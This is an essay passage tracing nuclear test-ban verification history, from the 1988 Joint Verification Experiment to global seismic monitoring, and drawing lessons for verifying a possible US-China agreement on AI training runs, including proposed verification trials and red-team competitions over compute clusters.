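The United States and the Soviet Union tried to settle some of their disagreement over the 150-kiloton limit by measuring each other's explosions. They began formal talks in November 1987 and carried out the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988, with one explosion in Nevada in August and another in Kazakhstan in September. Several dozen Soviet scientists watched the Nevada test.

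The Americans had placed an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion. Van der Vink and Paine report that this method gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Distant Soviet seismic instruments, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, gave 140 kilotons. American officials said the test had complied with the treaty, and they could well have been right, because the cable method had a margin of error of about 30 per cent. But they had treated similar readings from Soviet tests as evidence of violations.

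In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed new rules that let each take measurements at the other's test site and at seismic stations on the other's territory. The Senate approved the treaty that September without a dissenting vote, 16 years after Nixon had signed it. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test a month later, before the new rules took effect.

The experiment helped both governments agree on procedures, but it did not address the harder problem of detecting secret tests. The cable works only if the host announces the explosion and lets the other side drill a hole beside it. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some American officials saw this limitation as a virtue, because time spent on the cable would help them resist a complete ban. An AI trial that measured only declared training runs could become a similar distraction, so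 a trial in which the host tried to hide a run would be more useful.

Scientists outside government made progress on that harder problem. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to install three seismic stations around the Kazakhstan test site. Stations inside the country could record additional types of seismic wave, which made estimates more accurate. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor of K, combining them reduces the factor to:

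K^(1/√Z)

Three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two would together be accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. An AI trial could measure how much accuracy improves when investigators combine power readings, network records and repeated work.

A larger effort began in 1976, when the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members designed a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data, although no one was negotiating a treaty for all countries at the time. In their first international trial, in 1984, they mainly exchanged measurements that analysts had taken from seismic recordings. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged the recordings, and for the third, they began operating a prototype of the full system in 1995.

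When negotiations on a complete test ban opened in 1994, diplomats therefore had a largely tested design for the monitoring network. They finished the treaty in less than three years, and the network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, even though the explosion was smaller than a kiloton. The scientists had narrowed the technical disagreement, but too few US senators wanted a ban. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

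### Preparing through the AI dialogue

Daley thinks an AI version of the group would have to finish in less than two decades, and recommends short rounds of testing that might begin as separate national exercises or unofficial cooperation. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both work on nuclear weapons policy, similarly urge AI researchers to prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and to assemble technical advisers.

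Panda and McKeon also warn against designing verification around the worst case, since fear of what a rival might have can lead to costly responses. They stress the tedious work of defining terms and procedures. An AI agreement, for instance, would have to specify whether a company that pauses training for two months and then resumes has done one training run or two. If it counts as two, a company could stay below any threshold by taking breaks.

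They propose an expert verification exchange and more discussion between nuclear and AI specialists. Nuclear specialists could show AI researchers where negotiations over inspections tend to fail, while AI researchers could explain which nuclear methods do not work for software. But Panda and McKeon regard domestic and international politics as the main obstacle to verification, and an exchange among experts would have little influence on that.

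The official AI dialogue could bring the two governments into this work. Under the Institute for Progress plan for joint guidelines and verification measures, they would discuss which technologies they might use and whether they or a third party would audit. The institute's precedent for shared guidelines is the set of safety commitments that American and Chinese companies signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Neither the guidelines nor the discussions would commit either country to a limit.

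The institute wants the United States to set up a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists to build and test the equipment. Barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, by one optimistic count. A single rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions, so the institute suggests that companies donate hardware.

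Its most useful proposal is a competition in which teams make mock agreements about how they will use their clusters. A team could win a prize by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. Each cluster would use less than a megawatt, enough for about 700 H100 chips with their cooling. That is far smaller than a real training site, and the institute accepts that no competition would match the skill of a major intelligence service. Even so, the results would give negotiators measured rates of missed violations and false alarms.

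China might not trust equipment from an American government programme. The institute recognises this problem but thinks speed matters more than international support at the start. For a US-China agreement, that approach could end up taking longer, because Chinese officials might insist on repeating all the tests. Shih and colleagues emphasise research that both sides trust. That trust would be easier to build if Chinese engineers helped choose the tests and attack the equipment.

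Export rules could block this even if both governments agreed to it. In 1979 the United States proposed placing an American seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then, the United States had tightened its technology controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it decided it could not supply the equipment. The AI dialogue could avoid a similar failure by settling export permissions before choosing a test site.

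Testing verification equipment would not by itself give anyone the legal power to use it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* therefore recommends starting with an incomplete verification system that establishes legal powers and precedents, so that governments could close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. The two countries might begin with one declared civilian data centre each, a few practice visits and a fixed deadline for answering questions.
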